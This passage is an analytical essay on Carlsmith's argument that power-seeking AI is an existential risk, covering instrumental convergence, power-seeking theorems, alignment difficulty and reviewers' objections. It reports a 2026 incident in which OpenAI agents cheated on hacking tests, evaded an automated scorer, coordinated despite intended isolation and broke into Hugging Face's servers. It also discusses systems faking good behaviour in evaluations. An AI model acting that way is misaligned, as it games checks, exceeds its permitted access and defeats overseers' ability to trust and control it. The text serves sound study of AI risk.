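One objection to the practical standard is that it counts Bob as aligned even though he would steal as soon as he safely could. Christiano avoids this result by applying the word "aligned" only to motives. Carlsmith defends the practical standard as what people ultimately care about, since a client loses nothing if Bob never steals. But he doesn't think containment is as good as full PS-alignment, which would keep people safe without requiring them to predict or control a system's inputs. If a system's objectives would lead it to harm people or seize power in some physically possible situation, he calls that "a red flag about your project". He describes controlling such systems as "an extremely dangerous game".

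However, full PS-alignment would be a strange requirement for everyone we trust. Carlsmith thinks that almost all humans would seek power in some circumstances, so probably very few reliable employees would pass a test that covered every physically possible situation. The practical standard is a better fit for an argument about what will actually happen, but calling it "alignment" can mislead. Someone who gives premise 3 a low probability may be confident about AI systems' motives, or only about the external safeguards on those systems.

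### Whether AI systems have objectives

Both standards apply only to power-seeking that arises from problems with a system's objectives, which aren't always clear. Christiano acknowledged that words like "intention" and "motive" are hard to apply to an AI. He thought it would be a mistake to equate a system's incentives with what its developers optimised it for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but humans don't generally have an incentive to maximise it.

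Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, raises a related doubt in his review of Carlsmith's report, written as answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He worries that talk of objectives makes readers imagine single-minded, ambitious agents. His counterexample is a couch potato who spends most of his time at home playing video games. This man can plan, since he can consider going to the gym and decide to stay in, and he certainly has strategic awareness. Yet building him out of objectives, each pursued with great force, would seem almost impossible. Garfinkel compares it to strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object so that it hardly moves, when one badly placed rocket would send it flying. He doesn't think real couch potatoes depend on such a fragile balance, and he would often prefer to talk about a system's behaviour and the processes that shape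 it.

In replies that Open Philanthropy published with the review, Carlsmith agrees that confusion about objectives is one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead. But he thinks the couch potato does have objectives, such as eating snacks, watching good films and avoiding hassle. The couch potato would generally do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, so he may seem unambitious mainly because gaining power usually takes too much effort. Carlsmith also thinks the hard task is building something equally harmless that outperforms humans at science, strategy and hacking.

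The billion-dollar example shows that the couch potato would take power if doing so required little effort. It doesn't show that he would take it against anyone's wishes, as Bob would, which matters because premise 3 is about unintended power-seeking. Carlsmith concedes that people who are very good at science can resemble couch potatoes in many ways. He finds it fairly easy to imagine increasing their scientific ability without making them much more inclined to seek power.

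Garfinkel's example of a toy car shows why it matters whether we talk about objectives or behaviour. The car can start its engine or leave it off. Starting it makes many more journeys possible, so most possible objectives for the car's movements would favour starting it. Yet if people consistently penalised the car for starting, it would soon stay still. Giving it more speeds would make even more journeys possible but wouldn't make this training any harder.

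Carlsmith agrees that when people think about behaviour in this way, there doesn't seem to be much pressure towards seeking power. He worries more about good behaviour that comes from bad reasoning. A system that planned to seize power later might behave well in training, and its trainers would reinforce the plan along with the behaviour. An honest contractor and Bob could do identical work for a year, and the client couldn't tell from their behaviour which of them to trust with the password, but could if the client knew what each of them wanted.

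The argument can also be made without attributing objectives to the system. If a system reliably brings about some outcome in many complex situations, people might expect it to do the same in a new one, including by gaining power if that would help. Carlsmith admits that this prediction is weaker if the system learned to produce the outcome without any visible power-seeking. Developers will presumably train their systems that way, so the restated argument is somewhat weaker than the original.

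In another of Garfinkel's examples, trainers teach a system to avoid violence and to stay away from doors marked "FIRE EXIT". The training environment has only one such door, so the system learns to avoid only that door. Later, it uses other fire exits but still never harms anyone. Its behaviour is misaligned, but it isn't seeking power. Carlsmith replies that putting too little weight on a rule about doors doesn't seem like the kind of objective that power would help achieve. He says he needs to distinguish more clearly between objectives about outcomes and objectives about how to act.

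Garfinkel was also unsure how serious power-seeking has to be to count. Carlsmith accepts that some cases are fairly harmless, such as a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys instructions, and he chose not to narrow the definition. Under a strict reading, a single minor case would make a system practically misaligned. Garfinkel assumed some minimum level of seriousness when he gave premise 3 a probability of 15%, so his figure and Carlsmith's 40% may be for slightly different claims.

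## Why misaligned systems might seek power

Premises 3 and 4 concern misaligned power-seeking, but a system can have faulty objectives without seeking power. The electrical grid AI, for example, merely neglects town B. Carlsmith therefore connects misaligned behaviour in general to power-seeking through instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will by default seek power because power helps with most goals.

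### The argument applied to the electrical grid

Carlsmith's version covers any APS system that isn't fully aligned and whose misaligned behaviour involves planning, with strategic awareness, in pursuit of problematic objectives. He thinks that "in general and by default" such a system won't be fully PS-aligned either, so some possible input would lead it to seek power in unintended ways. The argument has four steps:

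1. In some circumstances, the system plans in pursuit of problematic objectives.
2. More power would help it achieve those objectives in those circumstances.
3. The models it plans with are accurate enough for it to recognise this.
4. So, by default, it will seek power in those circumstances.

If the grid AI is an APS system, it can work out that more computing power would help it supply town A and that it can't supply anyone after engineers remove it. If the argument is right, it will therefore try to take over other computers or resist removal in some storms, even though nobody gave it a goal involving computers or its own survival.

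In support of step 2, Carlsmith says that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition, and he suggests thinking of power as having more options. For example, suppose each of an agent's $n$ options has a random value between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the best one. On average it gets $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.5 with one option, 0.75 with three and 0.9 with nine. This holds whatever the agent values, as long as it can tell which option is best and having extra options has no downside.

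Bostrom lists five things that would help with most goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. Carlsmith gives an early example of AI systems learning to acquire resources. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders locked up ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences. But the environment was very simple, it isn't clear how much the agents were planning, and nobody was trying to train them not to take things.

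### Plans that a system never considers

Training might prevent step 4 by teaching the grid AI never to consider plans for gaining power, even if it still neglects town B. Garfinkel suggested that people, similarly, seldom consider plans that involve killing someone, perhaps because they have been taught so thoroughly not to.

Carlsmith replies that murder hardly ever serves people's objectives. Most people think it is wrong and also have many practical reasons to avoid it, so they lose nothing by ignoring the option. He would expect people to consider murder much more often if it regularly served their ends, as it might for a sociopath in a violent and lawless place. Similarly, the grid AI could easily learn to ignore hacking if hacking never helped town A. It is harder to be confident that the system would ignore hacking if hacking would often help and the system can see that.

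This reply shows only that developers shouldn't assume the habit will last. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim with possible exceptions, and he says it would be great news if systems that ignore opportunities for power turned out to be easy to train.

### Whether human ambition is a guide

Many intelligent people have little interest in power. The writer Maciej Cegłowski made this point about his roommate, and the psychologist Steven Pinker made it about women, whom he called an advanced form of intelligence that hadn't evolved into ruthless conquerors. Carlsmith replies, much as he does to Garfinkel's couch potato example, that most people don't think trying to start a billion-dollar company is worth the effort, but they would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

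Neither the cheque nor the couch potato's jumping jacks show that people would take power against anyone's wishes. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An AI with similar concerns could be very capable and still not take power against people's wishes.

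In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow points out that how much of a burden a superintelligent AI would find the pursuit of power depends on what it wants. Walking across the street for the cheque is a small burden only to someone who doesn't much mind walking. People who think a superintelligence could want almost anything therefore shouldn't be confident that it would mind pursuing power as little as people mind collecting the cheque.

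A different objection is that humans seek power because evolution often rewarded it, and AI systems won't share that history. Pinker, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have all argued this. But Carlsmith's argument starts from the usefulness of power and doesn't rely on an analogy with human ambition. Computing power would be useful to the grid AI whatever its history. Carlsmith also notes that some training methods resemble evolution, such as those that make many agents compete in a shared environment.

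He takes a stronger version of the objection more seriously. Evolution wasn't directed at producing capable creatures that don't seek power, but AI developers will be trying to build capable systems that don't, and this may not be very hard. As with plans that a system never considers, whether they succeed depends on how well training works.

### Valuing power and pursuing it

Gallow and Thorstad both separate two claims in Bostrom's standard statement of instrumental convergence. The first is that things like resources would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, though Bostrom presents it as a consequence. Gallow could do more of what he wants if he were a billionaire, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he would rather keep the time it would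 take and he might well fail.

He uses decision theory to test the second claim. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires, and gives her a choice between $n$ acts. He counts an act as convergent if the probability that she chooses it is greater than $1/n$. This is a very low bar, since with ten acts an 11% chance would be enough.

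Power wouldn't always help Sia. If all she wants is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving her own mind first would only delay the delivery. Gallow also proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires would favour each one. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what is likely, so this doesn't refute it, but the case for it has to depend on probabilities.

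Gallow finds that rational agents with random desires are biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve their current desires, and give them more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. Having more choices later can overlap with having power, but doesn't always. Thorstad notes that Gallow thinks disempowering humans could even reduce an AI's options, for example by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

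The bias towards preserving desires is also in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer wants it and so isn't failing to pursue something it wants.

Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and AI developers don't choose objectives at random. Training might make dangerous objectives much rarer than they are among all possible objectives, or more common if companies train systems for long, ambitious projects in which resources are nearly always useful. His results therefore show that we need to know something about a system's objectives before we can predict that it will seek power, not that real systems are unlikely to do so.

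### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to support instrumental convergence with mathematical proofs. The best known are in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Thorstad explains these proofs in detail before criticising them.

In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward $R(s)$ in each state $s$. A number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much it cares about later rewards. $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest total it could get by starting from $s$, with later rewards counting for less. The power of a state is then

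$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_R\!\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right],$$

where $E_R$ is the average over the rewards that the agent might turn out to have. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because power should reflect what the agent can still achieve, not what it already has. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues prove two main results. The first is that if the futures open from one state include a copy of those open from another, apart from the names of the states, the state with more futures has at least as much power on most assignments of rewards. "Most" here means that if any assignment of rewards is shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions give more power to the state with more futures as give more to the other. The second result is that, under one further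 condition, moving towards the state with more futures tends to be the best choice in the same sense.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two corners and stay in either one forever. It cares only about where it ends up, and the three possible endings are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutting down is best in two of the six possible orders, and entering the room is best in the other four. If the room had a hundred corners, entering it would be best in about 99% of cases.

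Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents will tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture that agents who care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that an argument for catastrophe needs something close to this conjecture, which Turner and colleagues haven't proved. In their sense, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever those are. Such an agent could use its power to benefit humanity, and would shut down if that were what it most wanted.

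He also questions what we can learn about real agents from the shuffling. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he was ever likely to become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the share of shuffles in which he would prefer a crime, but it hardly makes him more dangerous. Shuffled rewards matter only if a slightly different design or training process could easily have produced them.

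In another of Thorstad's examples, developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and every state in it is a harmless activity, such as counting sheep. With eight such states and two corners in the room, the best ending would be in Dreamland in 80% of cases. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland and do something harmless forever.

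Some theorems about power-seeking predict what an agent will do by counting the states each option leaves open. If sophisticated agents behaved this way, we could easily make AI systems safe by adding many nearly identical states that can be reached only through shutdown. It seems more likely that a sophisticated agent would realise these states are nearly the same, in which case counting them is a poor guide to what it will do. This is a serious problem for any prediction based on this method, because the result depends on how finely we divide up the possibilities. The theorems are still true of the model, but they give little reason to expect a trained system to resist shutdown.

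Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an older proof in 2015 that relies on trade-offs instead. Their agent values the universe by adding up the values of separate regions, one of which contains humans. If the best and worst states of the human region differ in value by at most $c$, the agent will extract resources from that region whenever it can use them to gain more than $c$ elsewhere. So an agent with limited concern for humans might still take the resources they need if it could gain enough by using them elsewhere.

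Thorstad replies that the proof gives no reason to expect a low value for the human region. He says designers could easily set it high, and the agent would then bring resources to humans from elsewhere. Designers could also limit how much the agent can value gains in other regions, or make it give less weight to acts that humans would probably judge catastrophic. These are good objections to the model, in which designers choose the numbers, but they are less reassuring about real AI systems, whose developers have to influence objectives indirectly through training.

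### How much power a system would want

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that even proof of widespread power-seeking wouldn't be enough for the argument. Most people want to be paid, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. He thinks the argument needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue certain goals so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

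In the example with random option values, the average result rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as the agent goes from one option to nine, but going from nine to ninety-nine adds only 0.09. Such an agent has good reason to gain a few options but much less reason to continue, and it might well stop if gaining more meant a fight with humans. An agent whose goal always benefits from more resources would have more reason to continue, so how much power a system seeks also depends on its objectives.

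Faulty objectives alone don't guarantee an extreme desire for power. Thorstad points out that a system would count as misaligned if it slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea. He also describes two much more serious faults. A system might care far too little about some kinds of human disempowerment, or it might value another goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs any harm to humans. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proof could have either fault.

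Thorstad accepts that training can produce wrong goals, but he doubts it will produce goals this bad. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to pursue the keys themselves. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks a system trained on most areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes. Stuart Russell imagined an AI that induces tumours in everyone alive because this is the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were superintelligent and its only aim were to cure cancer. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

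This shows that even an older language model can identify what is wrong with the plan, but it doesn't show what a system would do if it had that aim and the means to carry it out. Thorstad's question was also hypothetical, and infecting people would not have helped the model achieve anything.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also stronger than the six premises require. Premise 4 is that some deployed systems will seek power in high-impact ways, not that a wide range of intelligent agents would. Premise 5 concerns the combined effect of all their power-seeking. Many systems could each take a limited amount of power and together leave people with almost none, even if no single system sought to rule the world. Both premises are conditional on premise 3, but Thorstad drops this condition when he restates the argument. His criticism still applies to anyone who infers a high probability of disempowerment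 from the usefulness of power alone.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in the agents' messages to each other and in about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning.

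OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests in which each agent has to break into a program using one particular weakness. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs are impossible to break into this way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly.

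The agents had soon worked out how to produce the answers to their tests without solving them. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They hoped to find out how the scorer worked from data at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons that 100 agents gave during the hour when most joined the attack, and an agent could have several:

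| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

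About 60% of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% mainly by solutions or records of other attempts. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their analysis, found that it made mistakes, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The attack fits the four steps well. The agents' objective was problematic because they were trying to pass by means their instructions ruled out. They thought access to another company's servers might help, so they went after it. Carlsmith's list of possible power-seeking behaviour includes hacking, gaining credentials and secretly coordinating with other AI systems. Two-thirds of the 100 agents wanted infrastructure or credentials, and some sought new abilities without a clear idea of how they would use them.

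But most of the agents wanted this power for a very narrow purpose. They wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer read transcripts. If they had known that they could pass at once by submitting the answers they already had, most would have lost their main reason to attack Hugging Face. When agents planned to tamper with their own transcripts, the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw was always about fooling the scorer, not people.

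The agents also weren't consistently trying to preserve themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks or end their runs early, because the results might help the others. Carlsmith allows for something like this, since an agent can have reason to protect copies of itself, or other agents with similar goals, as well as itself. Many of the volunteers also believed they had already lost their chance to pass, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might also explain why they helped each other.

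The attack weakens Thorstad's argument from language models' moral understanding. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. None tried to alert a human. Some agents did act on their scruples. One refused to take part, another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it would be manipulative. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

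They also didn't study how the behaviour arose in training. Plausibly, training rewarded high scores and taught the agents to pursue them even by forbidden means. That would support the claim that systems trained to score well may seek unauthorised access when they can't pass honestly, which is narrower than instrumental convergence. We still wouldn't know whether the grid AI would seize computers to help town A. Nearly all the agents in the attack had the same kind of goal, they influenced one another, and nobody ran a comparison group. A better test of instrumental convergence would involve giving agents different goals, making extra access useful for only some of those goals, and seeing which agents tried to get it.

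## Whether aligned systems are much harder to build

Even if APS systems with faulty objectives tend to seek power, developers might find it easy to give them better objectives, or to use them only where they behave well. Premise 3 is that this will be much harder than building a system that seeks power in unintended ways but that somebody would still want to use.

### What the premise compares

Premise 3 is that it is much harder to build an APS system that is practically PS-aligned than one that will seek power in misaligned ways at some point but looks good enough for someone to deploy. A system is practically PS-aligned if it never seeks power in misaligned ways in actual use.

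The premise depends on how long the first team takes relative to the second, so a large $a$ alone doesn't make it true. If the first team needs forty years and the second needs thirty-eight, alignment is hard but the premise is false. If the first needs two years and the second needs two months, the premise is true, even though two years isn't long. Carlsmith distinguishes the absolute and relative difficulty of alignment when he explains his 40%, and he is unsure about both.

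The comparison depends on how hard it is to get a system to behave well, which accounts for most of $a$, and how hard it is to tell whether you have succeeded. If developers can easily spot a dangerous system, the second team has to work harder to get its product past the tests or find a buyer who doesn't mind the risk, so $m$ goes up. If nobody can spot one, $m$ goes down, but the first team's work gets harder too, since it can't fix faults it can't see.

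Carlsmith's first reason comes from ordinary engineering. It is easier to build a plane that flies than one that flies safely in many conditions, and easier to write an email program than a secure one, because meeting an extra requirement takes extra work. This makes $a$ larger than $m$ for nearly any technology, but not much larger, and people often reach an adequate standard after some accidents. His other reasons suggest that AI is an unusually difficult case.

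### How systems acquire the wrong objectives

The robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object had learned from an imperfect proxy. Carlsmith also describes an AI trained to race a boat. Its trainers rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course, so it drove in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. People respond to proxies in the same way. A railway builder paid by the mile has a reason to lay unnecessary track.

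Faults like the boat's are generally easy to fix while systems are weak and meet a limited range of inputs. Carlsmith expects them to become harder to fix as systems get better at finding unexpected solutions, the same ability that makes advanced AI useful.

He thinks human feedback may turn out to be a good enough signal, but only if it works without an unrealistic amount of supervision, reflects people's preferences about actions they can't understand, and gives the system no incentive to manipulate the people providing it. It would also have to keep up with rising capabilities at a competitive cost, or developers in a hurry would use something cheaper.

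None of these faults is yet power-seeking. A boat going round in circles isn't trying to gain anything beyond its points, and Carlsmith treats the kinds of power-seeking these faults would produce as a further question. The proxy problem is good evidence that objectives will be somewhat wrong, but it supports premise 3 only in combination with instrumental convergence.

A second problem is that training selects for outward performance, which more than one objective can produce, as the green arrows in Carlsmith's maze illustrate. This problem remains even when the measure of success is perfect.

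Human evolution is one of his examples, since people pursue sex and status while using birth control. In an experiment by David Ackley and Michael Littman, simulated creatures evolved in a world where trees hid them from predators. They became so attached to trees that creatures past reproductive age would starve rather than leave the trees.

Carlsmith suspects that this will happen often, for three reasons. First, a substitute objective may be simpler to learn, as avoiding injury is simpler than understanding genes. Second, it may give quicker feedback. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning anything. Agents do better if they also get a reward for seeing things they couldn't predict, which works rather like curiosity. Third, a great many objectives would lead a strategically aware system to behave well in training, because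 good behaviour gets it deployed, but few objectives involve valuing good behaviour for its own sake.

The third reason counts possible objectives, but as we saw with the power-seeking theorems, counting possibilities is a poor guide to what a particular process will produce. Carlsmith doesn't rely on it heavily. He also considers the opposite possibility, that once systems can understand the criteria, the best performers will be those that care about the criteria directly. Developers could search for inputs that expose bad objectives, or learn to read objectives from a network's internal states. He calls the frequency of the problem an open empirical question.

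### Telling a good system from a bad one

Engineers can make bridges and rockets reliable partly because they understand the physical principles and design each part accordingly. Machine learning developers understand their systems much less well. They choose the architecture, model size and training process, then have to run experiments on the trained model to find out what it has learned and how it is likely to behave.

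Research on interpretability, which tries to explain what goes on inside trained networks, is making progress. But as Carlsmith points out, developers don't need it to train a bigger model on harder tasks, and they probably don't need it to sell the model either. I think this is his best argument about relative difficulty, since interpretability may be necessary for building an aligned system but not for building a misaligned one that people still want to deploy.

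He doesn't claim that safety always requires this kind of understanding. People made some technologies safe mainly by experiment, and he thinks case studies would be revealing. Understanding a network's mechanisms also may not be enough, because it might still be hard to predict the decisions of an agent that thinks of options people never would.

Unlike a plane, an AI system might also try to look safer in tests than it is. A strategically aware system that could achieve more by being deployed has a reason to pass its evaluation whatever its objectives are. If it is better at deceiving people than they are at catching it, passing is weak evidence that it is safe. Carlsmith thinks computer security may be the closest parallel among familiar technologies, since its practitioners also have to plan for an opponent.

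He quotes an account of a simple version of this. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to keep his simulated organisms from reproducing too fast. After each mutation, his program measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some of them passed the test.

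The case shows that when a test decides what survives, selection can favour any way of passing it, including ways that defeat its purpose. This happened without any planning by the organisms. AI developers who retrain a model each time it fails an evaluation run some risk of selecting for ways of passing that defeat the evaluation's purpose.

Deliberate deception is the most direct way a dangerous system could seem attractive to deploy, but Carlsmith isn't sure how common it will be. To deceive its testers, a system has to care about what happens after the test, gain enough from deployment, and avoid being caught by people watching for deception. Without successful deception, he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems in time. Decision-makers could still deploy a dangerous system because it is very profitable and they overestimate their ability to control it, or because competitors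 are pressing them. In those cases, the premise depends on bad judgement or bad incentives as well as bad tests.

### The cost of error

Carlsmith's last reason is that mistakes may do much more harm than with other technologies. The damage from a bridge failure doesn't spread, but an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread and become harder to contain. He thinks a capable system that seeks power and can copy itself would be more like the virus. If a virus had a significant chance of killing nearly everyone, its storage facility should be able to survive a nuclear attack, a much higher standard than bridges have to meet. He isn't reassured by the safety record of high-security biological laboratories or nuclear facilities.

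High stakes raise both $a$ and $m$. They raise $a$ because the first team has less room to learn by trial and error. They also frighten buyers, regulators and the developers themselves, which raises $m$ by making it harder to make a doubtful system attractive. The increase in $m$ will be small if the people who decide don't see the danger or won't suffer most of the harm. The argument from high stakes therefore supports premise 3 much more strongly when combined with poor tests than it does alone.

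It also applies mainly to systems that people couldn't stop. Early APS systems may be weak enough for developers to make mistakes with them and recover, which is how aviation became safe. One of the reviewers' main disagreements is whether this practice would prepare anyone for stronger systems.

### Garfinkel's case that good behaviour is easy to select for

Garfinkel, who gives premise 3 a probability of 15%, thinks it is his most important disagreement with Carlsmith. He accepts that safety takes extra work, but argues that some failures of a technology arise much more naturally than others. You could make trousers explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers would cause them to explode. He considers it an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like a plane that crashes or trousers that explode.

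Garfinkel examines two ways training might go wrong. The first is that a system might learn too narrow a rule. He accepts that this could happen, as in his fire-exit example, but thinks the failure would have to be extraordinarily large for consistent penalties against violence and coercion to produce a system that tries to conquer the world. Only a tiny proportion of possible ways of behaving amount to successful conquest, so a random error in training would be very unlikely to produce one. Something would have to push strongly in that direction, and he doesn't see what would.

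The second possibility is that human raters reward bad behaviour by mistake, as they did when a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object. Garfinkel replies that a helpful assistant can't turn into a competent conqueror in one step. Along the way it would make clumsy attempts at conquest, manipulate people in smaller ways, and display skills that an assistant never needs, so raters would have to approve of increasingly terrible behaviour for a long time.

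This is a strong argument against gradual corruption by bad ratings, but it doesn't address Carlsmith's main worry, that a system will behave well in training because it plans to seize power later. A scientific AI, for example, might acquire the goal of learning as much science as possible, and realise that people would stop it from taking resources now but might not be able to later. He admits that this is "a pretty specific kind of story", and he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen.

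Garfinkel partly anticipates the reply. If a system improves by trying things out in the real world, people will see its early attempts and could easily stop it, but they may not notice a strategy it works out in an internal simulation that nobody can read. He says he is fairly confused about how much a system's ability to plan adds to the risk. His 15% therefore seems to reflect doubt that anyone has explained why training would fail so badly, more than confidence that training will work.

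I think his comparison with evolution is more useful. AI trainers would almost never reward murder, and they could regularly reward a system for giving up power, such as by letting someone switch it off. Even humans, whose ancestors often gained from violence, treat some acts as close to unthinkable. If you learned that you could achieve a goal you care deeply about by killing an acquaintance with your bare hands, you would probably decide not to. Garfinkel finds it easy to imagine training an AI to react the same way to a wide range of unwanted plans.

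Carlsmith says this is one of his main sources of optimism, but he sees two difficulties. First, a system that avoids what its trainers penalised may do something similar that they didn't think of. If they taught it not to murder anyone, it might freeze people instead. Second, trainers can't penalise everything that resembles seeking power, because they want the system to do some of it, such as learning useful information. They need a fairly precise idea of which kinds are acceptable, and the system's aversion to the others has to last as it becomes more capable.

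Both men describe the same engineering task but disagree about how large it is. Garfinkel's argument works best against world conquest, but premise 3 also covers much less extreme behavior. A system that stole login credentials to get its work done would count if the case were serious enough. A helpful assistant is much closer to that system than to one that tries to conquer the world, and a narrow error about which rules apply might be enough to cause the theft.

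### Wallace and Thorstad

The philosopher David Wallace, who gave premise 3 a probability of 30%, suspects that learning to build APS systems is closely connected with learning to understand their goals and motivations. He also doubts that people will teach these systems their goals with anything as crude as training data. If he is right, the two teams share most of their work, and anyone who can build the tempting but dangerous system will know nearly enough to build the safe one. Then $a$ won't be much larger than $m$, even if both are enormous.

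This objection is well aimed because it would defeat the premise even if alignment is very hard. Carlsmith's point about interpretability is the natural reply, since developers have made systems more capable without understanding them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports him, since investigators had to work out the agents' reasons afterwards. Wallace could answer that these agents still fall short of full APS systems, and that the remaining progress will require the understanding he has in mind. Each capability that developers add without that understanding makes this answer less plausible.

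His suspicion doesn't determine what probability to give premise 3. One anonymous reviewer thought further progress in capabilities might require better control over how AI systems make decisions, but still gave the premise a probability of 80%.

Thorstad, who also criticized the power-seeking theorems, gave premise 3 a probability of only 0.1%. In his review, he asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and more clarity about planning and strategic awareness. These doubts would lower his estimate, because without a good reason to expect power-seeking, there is no good reason to expect that avoiding it will be hard.

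But 0.1% is a very confident figure. Suppose someone thinks that premise 3 is certainly false unless some version of instrumental convergence is true, and that it has Carlsmith's 40% chance if one is. To reach 0.1% overall, the probability $q$ that some version is true has to satisfy

$$0.40 \times q = 0.001,$$

which gives $q = 0.0025$. So this person would have to be 99.75% sure that no version of the thesis holds for the systems people will build. With 95% confidence, they would get 2%, which is twenty times as high. Gaps in the existing proofs are a reason to distrust the proofs. They aren't a reason for near certainty that the conclusion is false, particularly when the conclusion is about how training will turn out and not about a theorem.

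### Soares and the time available

At the other end, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both gave premise 3 a 75% probability. Kokotajlo expects alignment to be difficult. Lifland objects that the wording leaves out cases where people deploy systems that aren't even superficially attractive.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, is more pessimistic than either. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he gives 95% to the corresponding premise in the three-premise version of the argument, and 90% to premise 3 in a set of quick estimates for all six premises. Because he puts strong incentives at 100%, the two figures should match, so the difference is a fair measure of how rough his estimates are.

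The first of his two arguments is about what people will be willing to deploy. He expects the period just before dangerous AI arrives to be chaotic, more like *Catch-22* than *Saving Private Ryan*. A laboratory might find its system drawing up plans to kill all humans and simply retrain it until it no longer seemed to be doing so. Staff who objected might have too little influence to prevent this. Or a government might already be recklessly running a stolen copy, and the laboratory might decide that its own deployment would be safer.

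These are reasons to think that $m$ is low, since people who are desperate enough will deploy a system that doesn't look very good. They therefore support the premise as worded. Carlsmith replied to Soares that the heads of leading laboratories would react much more strongly if they saw literal plans to kill everyone, though he was less sure about subtler warning signs. He could easily imagine the case of the reckless government. He also said that incompetence sometimes leads to excessive caution, as with nuclear power, where the public reacted strongly to small incidents.

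Soares's second argument is that people could fail at alignment even if it isn't exceptionally hard. They would fail if it took longer than the time between when the first team builds a sufficiently capable system and when someone deploys one. He doesn't expect an obstacle unlike any humanity has faced, but he compares hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that your code won't have bugs.

This may be correct, but it isn't obviously an argument for premise 3. Suppose it takes thirty years of research to produce a tempting and dangerous system, and two more years to produce one that is practically PS-aligned. Then $a$ is only about 7% larger than $m$, which nobody would call "much harder". But if a rival is going to deploy within six months, nobody will finish the extra two years of work in time, so the catastrophe Soares describes could happen even if premise 3 is false.

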